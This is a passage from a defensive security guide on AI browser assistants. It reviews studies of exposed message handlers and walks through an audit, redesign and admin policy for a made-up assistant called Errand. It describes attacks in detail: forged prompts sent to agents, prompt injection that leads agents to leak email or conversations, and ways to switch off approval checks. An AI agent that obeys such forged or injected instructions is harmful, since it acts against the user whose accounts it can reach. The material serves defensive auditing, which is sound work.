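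A data-flow tool could make the opposite mistake and treat Anthropic's later repair, the list of nine fixed prompts, as safe. The repair resembles the one for the fetching handler, because no text from the page reaches the model. Fass and colleagues excluded 12 flows as unexploitable because the attacker could only call functions that the developer had defined. By that standard, Claude's extension would have passed, even though a forged click could still start a task that read the user's Gmail. The tool might also have missed the click, since it looks for incoming messages.

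Older methods can still find some flaws in assistants. Comet's `RUN_IDLE_TEST` accepted an address and returned the page's contents, almost exactly like the fetching example. A data-flow tool could have found this flaw if its list of sensitive functions included the debugger function that Comet used. Commands that start a task are harder, because someone has to judge what the agent could do with them.

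### Studies of AI assistants

In *Site Isolation is Dead*, Lee, Keum and colleagues (2026) examined two open-source AI browsers and seven extensions that use AI models. They searched the Chrome Web Store for "AI agent" in October 2025, chose suitable extensions from the first 40 results, and added others popular on GitHub. One of the seven, Sider, had 6 million users.

All nine products were vulnerable. The researchers could send forged prompts to the agents and read their stored data, including conversations and access keys for AI services. In one demonstration, they obtained the victim's conference submission and sent phishing emails in the victim's name. They attribute the forged prompts to a failure to verify that a prompt came from the user, which was also the problem in Comet and Claude in Chrome.

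However, Lee and colleagues, like Kim and Lee, assume that the attacker has already taken over a renderer process. That is a realistic danger, because at least once every two months, on average, researchers have disclosed a Chrome flaw that allows it. But the study doesn't show whether an ordinary web page could command any of the nine. The sample is also small and includes none of the assistants in the main cases of 2025 and 2026.

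The larger recent scans mostly look for extensions that misuse data themselves. In *CodeX*, Ahmadpanah, Gobbi and colleagues (2025) found 1,588 extensions with risky data flows, checked 339 by hand and judged that 212 of those violated users' privacy. Palo Alto Networks studied malicious extensions that pose as AI tools. Neither study counts legitimate assistant extensions that accept commands from the wrong sender.

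AI may also be adding new flaws, since many developers now use it to write code. In *When AI Takes the Wheel* (2025), nine language models wrote Chrome extensions from 140 prompts, and a scan with CoCo found 18% to 50% of the extensions vulnerable. These rates are far higher than those from the store scans, but they don't show that AI writes worse extensions than people do, because the prompts weren't a random sample of what developers build.

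Language models might be better than older tools at finding flaws in assistants, because they can read a handler and consider what its commands are for. *JavaSith* (2025) combines a language model with ordinary code scanning and a sandbox, a closed environment where the extension runs under observation. The sandbox can speed up the clock to trigger code that waits before it does harm. The researchers tested JavaSith on case studies of malicious code, not on a large sample, so the results don't show how many exposed handlers a model would miss or wrongly flag. JavaSith also used a model small enough to run inside a browser, and the best current models would probably do better.

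### The missing numbers

Nobody appears to have published a count of AI assistants with exposed message handlers. *Two Heads are Better Than One* (Chaudhry, Dalla Valle and Fass, 2026) reports that the Chrome Web Store had nearly 200,000 active extensions in December 2025. At the rate in the DoubleX study, about 240 would be vulnerable. There is no good reason to apply that rate to assistants, because their makers often want their own websites to start tasks, while many other extensions don't need to accept commands from a website.

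Scanning the whole store would also miss Comet's extensions, which aren't listed there, and the flaws in Atlas, Gemini in Chrome and Claude Dispatch, which weren't in extensions. Kim and Lee's results suggest that built-in extensions deserve more attention, since 15 of the 40 vulnerable extensions they found came with Opera or the Korean browser Whale.

The scans examine code, not attacks, so they also can't show how often criminals use these flaws. Attacks would be hard to count even with access to users' computers, because a hijacked agent's actions look like the user's own.

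*Browser Extension (In)Security* (Fass, 2024) reports that, over three years, extensions containing malware had about 280 million users, while extensions with known vulnerabilities had about 3 million. This suggests that malicious extensions were the much larger problem, although the second figure leaves out undiscovered flaws. A single popular assistant can also change the comparison. When Koi Security published ShadowPrompt, it reported that Claude's extension alone had more than 3 million users.

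## How to audit an assistant's permissions and messages

Automated scans can miss a message handler that accepts natural-language text, so someone has to read the assistant's code and judge what its messages can do. Outsiders can do this too, because Chrome stores every installed extension's manifest and scripts as ordinary files on the user's computer. The audit has six steps, most of them based on mistakes in real assistants.

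### An assistant called Errand

Errand is a made-up assistant from a company at `example.com`. Users type tasks in its side panel, and the company's website at `app.example.com` can also start tasks. This is a shortened version of its manifest:

```
{
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "Errand",
  "version": "2.4",
  "permissions": ["sidePanel", "storage", "scripting", "tabs",
                  "history", "nativeMessaging"],
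  "host_permissions": ["https://*/*"],
  "background": { "service_worker": "worker.js" },
  "side_panel": { "default_path": "panel.html" },
  "content_scripts": [
    { "matches": ["https://*.example.com/*"], "js": ["bridge.js"] }
  ],
  "externally_connectable": { "matches": ["https://*.example.com/*"] },
  "web_accessible_resources": [
    { "resources": ["panel.html"], "matches": ["https://*.example.com/*"] }
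  ]
}
```

The service worker has four message handlers, two for web pages and two for the extension's own parts:

```
chrome.runtime.onMessageExternal.addListener((message, sender) => {
  if (!sender.origin.endsWith("example.com")) return;
  if (message.type === "open_panel") openPanel(sender.tab.id);
  if (message.type === "run_task") startAgent(message.prompt);
});

chrome.runtime.onMessage.addListener((message, sender, reply) => {
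  if (message.type === "read_tab") {
    readTab(message.tabId).then(reply);
    return true;
  }
  if (message.type === "set_mode") saveMode(message.mode);
});
```

The website uses `read_tab` to display the sources of a summary. It posts a request to its own page, and the content script `bridge.js` forwards the request to the service worker and posts the answer back to the page. The panel uses `set_mode` when the user changes the approval mode.

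Errand can also send receipts to an accounting program on the computer. Errand keeps a connection open to the company's server, which sends it tasks the user has scheduled on the website. To run these tasks unattended, the extension opens the panel with a `mode` setting in its address that turns off approvals.

### Drawing the trust zones

A reviewer can start by sketching the assistant's trust zones, which are groups of components that trust each other. In its Comet audit, published in February 2026, Trail of Bits put browser profiles, cookies and browsing data in one zone and Perplexity's chat and agent sessions in the other. The auditors then drew a path between the zones for each of the agent's tools, such as fetching a page or searching the history. Each path was a way for private data to leave or for an attacker to act as the user.

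Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) gives a more general model with four zones. They are the agent's chat, the servers that run the model, the websites the user visits (each a separate zone), and the rest of the internet. The firm looks for four kinds of unwanted path:

- Untrusted text enters the chat.
- Private data from a website enters the chat.
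- Data from the chat changes something on a website or in the browser.
- Data from the chat leaves for the outside.

These paths become more dangerous in combination. Untrusted text can make an agent state something false, and if the agent can also send requests, an attacker can extract the conversation. If it can read the user's accounts as well, the attacker can take their email. Changing a website can be harmful too. In one test, a malicious page made an agent open a sign-in link that put the user in the attacker's account, where they might have entered private information. (Trail of Bits doesn't name the products, because their makers declined coordinated disclosure.)

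By these definitions, `run_task` lets untrusted text into the chat, even though the agent doesn't read a page. But the model doesn't include other extensions, and it doesn't separate websites that can command the agent from those the agent only reads. A sketch of Errand needs separate zones for the extension, the company's servers, `app.example.com`, the company's other subdomains, all other websites, other extensions, and programs on the computer. Any path from another zone into the extension's zone is an entrance.

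### Step 1: List every entrance

Developers often compress their code, but the names of Chrome's functions usually survive, so a text search finds most entrances.

| Entrance | What to search for | What Errand has |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from websites and other extensions | `onMessageExternal`, `onConnectExternal` | `open_panel`, `run_task` |
| Messages that pages post to a content script | Listeners for `message` | `bridge.js`, which forwards everything |
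| Clicks and other events on a page | Other event listeners in content scripts | None |
| Extension pages that websites can load | `web_accessible_resources` | `panel.html` |
| Settings in an extension page's address | `location.search`, `location.hash` | `mode` |
| Local programs | `connectNative`, `sendNativeMessage` | The accounting program |
| Server connections | `WebSocket`, `EventSource`, `fetch` | Scheduled tasks |

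The forged click in Claude's extension shows why an audit should check for page events, and Weizman's attack on Claude Dispatch shows why it should include servers.

An attacker can also combine entry points. Errand's manifest lets company websites load `panel.html`, so a script on any of them can load the panel with approvals turned off. Claude's panel had a similar setting in its address, but outsiders had no known way to use it.

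A search of the extension alone can miss a way to attack the assistant through a separate program. After Lee and colleagues reported their attack on the AI browser BrowserOS, its developers moved prompt handling to an MCP server on the user's computer. The researchers found that an attacker's web page could then send prompts straight to that server. The new design was worse because the attacker no longer needed to take over a browser process first.

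### Step 2: List everyone who can run code at each admitted origin

The company's DNS records list its subdomains. For each one, the reviewer writes down who can put a script there. Errand's list might look like this:

- `app.example.com`: the company's developers, and the suppliers of its analytics and customer-support scripts
- `www.example.com`: the marketing staff, who can add scripts without asking the developers
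- `community.example.com`: the supplier of the forum software, and anyone who finds an XSS flaw in it
- `status.example.com`: the outside company that hosts the page
- `promo.example.com`: anyone who registers the name that the company abandoned at a hosting service

Suppliers' scripts belong on the list even if the company loads them deliberately. In the discussion on Mozilla's bug tracker, rpl asked about scripts that a page loads from another domain, and another participant later confirmed that Chrome lets such scripts use the page's messaging channel.

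Other extensions belong on every line. They can't send messages directly because Errand's manifest has no `ids` field, but an extension with access to `app.example.com` can send them from the page. The Hacker News' report of one extension hijacking five assistants shows that this is a practical concern.

### Step 3: List what each handler can read, change or start

The reviewer follows each handler to the browser functions it calls. The reviewer also checks whether the handler replies, because an attacker who gets data in a reply doesn't need another way to send it out.

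`open_panel` only shows the panel. `read_tab` returns the text of any open tab, since Errand has access to every encrypted site. `set_mode` only changes a setting, but an attacker could use it to turn off approvals and then send `run_task`.

`run_task` can do whatever the agent can do, so every permission in the manifest adds to its power. Errand needs `history` only when a user wants to find a page they visited last week, but an attacker who can start a task can search the history too. This is a good reason to follow the principle of least privilege, giving a program only the access it needs. Limiting an extension's privileges limits what an attacker can exploit, according to Google's security guide for extension developers.

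With the results of all three steps, the reviewer can fill in this table:

| Entrance | Who can use it | What they can read, change or start |
|---|---|---|
| `open_panel` | Any script on `example.com` or a subdomain | Opens the panel |
| `run_task` | Any script on `example.com` or a subdomain | Starts any task on any site where the user is signed in |
| `read_tab`, through `bridge.js` | Any script on `example.com` or a subdomain | Reads any open tab |
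| `set_mode`, through `bridge.js` | Any website that opens an `example.com` page in a new window | Turns off approvals |
| `panel.html` with `mode` in its address | Any script on `example.com` or a subdomain | Loads a panel that doesn't ask for approval |
| Accounting program | The program's maker, or malware on the computer | Puts text in the agent's chat |
| Server connection | Anyone who can use the user's account on the website, including other extensions | Starts any task without approval |

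The `set_mode` handler accepts only internal messages, but an unrelated site can still reach it because `bridge.js` never checks who posted a message. The site can open `app.example.com` in a new window and post a `set_mode` message to it, which the content script will forward. The same site could request a tab's text, but the answer would go to the Errand page, where the site couldn't read it.

### Step 4: Check the sender, and write down what the check can't prove

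Errand's test for `endsWith("example.com")` looks like a restriction, but it accepts every subdomain. It would also accept `https://notexample.com`, which only the manifest keeps out. The handler should compare the whole origin and make sure that the message came from the main page of a tab:

```
const fromApp =
  sender.origin === "https://app.example.com" && sender.frameId === 0;
```

The exact comparison with 0 matters because a check that only refused positive numbers would also accept a sender with no `frameId`. According to pub.dev's *MessageSender class*, a reference for writing extensions in the Dart language, `frameId` is present only when the sender is in a tab.

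Developers shouldn't copy the official examples uncritically. Google's guide recommends restricting external connections to trusted sources, but its sample manifest admits `https://*.google.com/*`. A developer who substituted their own domain would repeat the mistake in Comet and Claude's extension. The guide also warns that a compromised content script could send internal messages, yet its sample handler only checks whether the message contains an `allowedAction` field, which any sender could add.

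For internal messages that carry a task, Lee and colleagues recommend checking that `sender.origin` is the extension's own origin and that `sender.url` is the exact address of its panel. The browser fills in the origin from its own records, so an attacker who takes over a web page's process can't forge it. In Errand, this check would stop `set_mode` messages that come through `bridge.js`. The check wouldn't be enough while websites can load `panel.html`, because a panel embedded in a malicious page would have the right origin and address.

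For long-lived connections, Extension.js advises checking the sender once, when the connection opens, and then checking the contents of every message. The extension should close the connection at the first bad message.

The reviewer should also write down what each check can't prove. A message that passes `fromApp` came from the main page of a tab at `app.example.com`. The check doesn't show which script sent it, whether the user clicked anything, or whether the user wanted the result.

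These notes help the reviewer decide what a handler may do. Opening a panel is acceptable even if an unknown script sent the message, but starting a task isn't.

### Step 5: Check what an approval covers and who can turn it off

An approval request should describe one action in terms the user can judge, such as sending a specific invoice to a specific address. Errand requests approval only once, before a task begins, so the user approves the wording of the task without knowing which steps the agent will take.

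Trail of Bits suggests letting users preview the exact text that a tool passes to the model, which would reveal hidden instructions. But the firm admits that people are unlikely to read long documents carefully and may accept them blindly, so it recommends previews mainly for short text or alongside software that flags suspicious passages.

To see who can turn approvals off, the reviewer searches for every place where the code reads or changes the approval mode. In Errand, an outsider can turn them off through `set_mode`, the panel's address or a scheduled task.

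Chrome lets content scripts use an extension's local storage by default, so an attacker who takes over the process of a page with an Errand content script could also read the user's conversations or change the approval mode in that storage. Lee and colleagues recommend preventing this with a single call that restricts the storage to the extension's trusted parts. They also advise against sending secrets to content scripts. Sider, one of the products they studied, let its content scripts read the key for the AI service just to check that the service was available, a check the background script could have done.

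The approval check should run in the function that carries out the action as well as in the panel, to avoid the gap that Comet's MCP interface seems to have had.

### Step 6: Test refusals in every release, and deal with old versions

Most software tests confirm that a feature works. If a developer accidentally deletes a sender check, every one of those tests still passes, because the legitimate website can still open the panel. An assistant therefore needs tests that send forbidden messages and fail if the extension accepts them. For Errand, the tests would include:

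- a message from `community.example.com`
- a message from an `app.example.com` page embedded in another site
- a `set_mode` message from a content script
- a panel address with approvals turned off
- an `open_panel` message that also contains a prompt

The build should also stop if the manifest has changed since the last review, so nobody can widen a pattern or add a permission unnoticed.

The tests have to run for every release because a partial fix can leave a flaw in place for a long time. Udinmwen reported in July that Anthropic's extension still had a bypass after several warnings.

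A fixed extension doesn't protect people who still have the old version. But an AI assistant's extension can't do much without the company's server, so Errand's server could reject any version older than the fix and tell the user to update. Some people would lose the assistant until they update, including employees whose companies test each update first.

Trail of Bits warns that many agentic browsers also use versions of Chromium that are weeks or months behind on security patches. On those browsers, the check that stops messages from a hijacked web page is especially valuable.

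### Redesigning Errand

The company could keep all of Errand's entrances and add the missing checks. But removing an entrance is more reliable, since nobody can forget the check on a handler that no longer exists. This is the new manifest:

```
{
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "Errand",
  "version": "3.0",
  "permissions": ["sidePanel", "storage", "scripting"],
  "optional_permissions": ["history", "nativeMessaging"],
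  "optional_host_permissions": ["https://*/*"],
  "background": { "service_worker": "worker.js" },
  "side_panel": { "default_path": "panel.html" },
  "externally_connectable": { "matches": ["https://app.example.com/*"] }
}
```

**Users enter tasks only in the panel.** The company deletes `run_task`, so no website can send Errand a prompt. The company's website loses its one-click "Try this" buttons, and people who find a useful prompt there have to copy it. The company can put examples in the panel, but it has to update the extension to change them. A malicious page could still persuade someone to paste a harmful prompt, though the person would see what they were submitting.

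**The website can still open the panel.** The `open_panel` handler uses the `fromApp` check and reads only the message's type. According to Google's *chrome.sidePanel*, an extension can open its panel only in response to a user action, so a page can't keep opening it by itself.

This rule makes the button somewhat unreliable. In *Sidepanel must be opened in response to a user gesture* (Cooper, 2024), developers reported that such buttons had stopped working in Chrome 127. Google fixed an unintended change, but people with the 1Password extension still had trouble in 2025, because a message from that extension could interrupt the link between the click and the panel. Errand's website should therefore tell users that they can click the toolbar icon instead. The button wouldn't work in Firefox even with a content script to relay the message, because Firefox doesn't count clicks on ordinary web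 pages as user actions for an extension (MDN, *User actions*).

**Users share tabs themselves.** The company removes `bridge.js` and `read_tab` and adds a "Share this tab" button to the panel. Users then have to click once for each tab they share, and the website can no longer display a summary's sources.

**Only the panel can change the approval mode.** The panel ignores settings in its address, and websites can't load it. Users create scheduled tasks in the panel, where they approve the wording and any steps that will run unattended. The extension stores the task, and the server can only trigger it. Some users will miss being able to schedule tasks from a phone or another computer.

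**Rarely used permissions become optional.** Extension.js' *Security checklist* recommends optional permissions for anything outside an extension's core functions. Errand requests `history` the first time a user wants to search their history, and `nativeMessaging` when they connect the accounting program. It can give up either permission afterward. But each request interrupts the user in the middle of a task, and a user who refuses may think Errand is broken.

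Access to websites works the same way. Errand asks for access to each site when it first needs it, which limits a hijacked agent to sites the user has already allowed. A task that reaches a new site has to wait for the user, which will irritate people who let Errand work while they do something else. If they grant access to every site to avoid the questions, they lose this protection.

Errand can show its panel before it has access to any site. Google's *Design a superior user experience with the new Side Panel API* points out that a side panel needs no host permissions and that developers don't have to insert their interface into an untrusted page.

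Trail of Bits recommends going further and giving the agent a separate tool for each service, such as one for Gmail, instead of one general tool. That would suit an assistant with a few fixed jobs, but Errand would need dozens of tools and would still fail on unusual sites. The firm also suggests running the agent in a separate browser without the user's sign-ins. This is probably the strongest protection, but the user would have to sign in again for anything private, and few people would want to use Errand that way.

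After the redesign, a script on `app.example.com` can use the extension only to open the panel. The company's other subdomains can't contact the extension. Someone who took over the company's servers could still direct the agent, because the model runs there.

### Limiting the sites an agent can reach

The new Errand is still vulnerable to prompt injection because it reads pages that strangers write. A browser can reduce the damage by limiting which sites the agent can use during a task.

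Trail of Bits proposes a version of the same-origin policy for agents. The browser would keep a list of the origins whose content has entered the chat. With an empty list, the agent could send requests anywhere. After it had read content from one origin, it could send requests only there, and after it had read content from two, it couldn't send any. This would stop an agent from copying email to an attacker's site, but it would also stop it from adding a flight confirmation from the user's email to their calendar.

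Google chose a more flexible design for Gemini's agent in Chrome. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins for each task. The agent can only read the origins in one set, but it can also click and type on those in the other. If the user wants to buy the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site might be read-only while the grocery shop is writable. A gating function determines which origins are relevant to the task. It never receives the contents of web pages, so a malicious page can't directly cause it to add another site.

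The browser enforces part of this by withholding content from the model. If an advertisement comes from an origin outside both sets, the browser shows it to the user but doesn't pass it to the model. Chrome also allows the model to write only known, public web addresses, because an agent could otherwise leak a secret by putting it in an address.

In December 2025, Parker wrote that Chrome's first version simplified the full design by tracking only the writable set, because Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tuning them.

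A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content. Chrome also asks the user before the agent visits certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. It tries to ask before purchases, messages and other important steps. The list of sensitive sites is fixed, so these prompts are more predictable than those that depend on a model's judgment of which steps are important.

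Parker gives no success rates for these defenses, but Lee and colleagues tested a similar design on two open-source products. They stopped web content from influencing the agent's plan and had another model check each action. The success rate of prompt injection fell from 89% to 0% in BrowserOS and from 52% to 0% in the extension Nanobrowser. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 20% to 14% in BrowserOS and rose from 27% to 29% in Nanobrowser. These were simple attacks that only tried to make the agent open one address, and with 100 tasks the differences in completion could be partly chance. The results still suggest that this kind of check can work without making an agent much less useful.

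Chrome's critic and gating function, like Anthropic's classifier, start from the user's goal, so they would not help much against a forged task. The confirmations would still appear, so they are more useful in that case.

Other browsers may not have similar limits. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) studied seven agentic browsers and found that their rules for how agents could use web content varied widely, so a company that has approved one can't assume that another is equally safe.

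### What administrators can do

Companies that manage their employees' Chrome browsers can keep other extensions off an assistant's website, which would stop attacks like ClaudeBleed. Google's *Configure ExtensionSettings policy* describes the setting, `runtime_blocked_hosts`. It stops an extension from running scripts on the listed sites, reading their cookies or changing their network requests. An administrator could write this policy for Errand:

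```
{
  "*": {
    "runtime_blocked_hosts": ["*://app.example.com"]
  },
  "ERRAND_EXTENSION_ID": {
    "minimum_version_required": "3.0",
    "runtime_blocked_hosts": ["*://payroll.example.net"]
  }
}
```

The asterisk entry keeps other extensions away from Errand's website. The second entry keeps Errand off the payroll site and disables versions older than 3.0, including any the company installed.

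According to Chromium's *Extension Settings Full Description*, this policy's asterisk entry applies only to extensions without an entry of their own. If the administrator later adds an entry for a password manager, even just to install it automatically, the password manager can change `app.example.com` again unless the new entry repeats the block.

Blocking also stops password managers, ad blockers and accessibility tools from working on the listed sites unless the administrator makes exceptions, and each exception is another extension that could command the assistant. Each list holds at most 100 entries, which is enough for the websites of a few assistants but not for every site an agent should avoid. The description doesn't mention the `debugger` permission, so a company should test whether the block works for an assistant that controls pages that way.

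The policy applies only to browsers the company manages, so it wouldn't stop an attack from an employee's home computer through a service like Claude Dispatch.

Administrators can also block API permissions. If an extension requires a blocked permission, Chrome won't install or load it. If the permission is optional, the extension works normally, but Chrome refuses the permission when the extension requests it. A company could ban `nativeMessaging` and still use the new version of Errand, but the old version wouldn't load.

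Google has separate policies for Gemini's agent, which isn't an extension. *Gemini in Chrome* lists one policy that controls the agent and two that set the web addresses where it may or may not act. Google Cloud states that companies can now turn the agent on for eligible Google Workspace users. A cautious company could begin by allowing it only on a few sites that hold no sensitive data.

### What store review checks

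Most users don't have an administrator to set these policies and may rely on the Chrome Web Store to keep out dangerous extensions. Google's *Chrome Web Store review process* explains that reviewers use automated systems to help check whether each submission complies with the store's policies. They must verify that an extension needs every permission it requests and uses each one appropriately. They look more closely at new developers, dangerous permissions, access to many sites and large changes to the code. Google bans code that is deliberately hard to understand but allows compressed code.

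The old version of Errand could well pass this review. It uses all its permissions for features that its users want, and the company isn't trying to deceive anyone. Google doesn't mention, in its description of the review, checking which websites can send messages to an extension or what those messages can do. A reviewer might notice an obvious flaw, but a listing in the store isn't evidence that anyone looked for one.

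The review may also do little to stop extensions that attack assistants, because an extension that asks for access only to `app.example.com` would attract less attention than one that asks for access to every site.

Google re-examines published extensions from time to time and can remove them, but removal doesn't always protect existing users quickly. If Google finds malware, Chrome disables the extension on every computer and users can't turn it back on. For other serious violations, Google removes the extension from the store immediately, but Chrome disables installed copies only if the developer hasn't fixed the problem after several weeks. Users can turn those copies back on.
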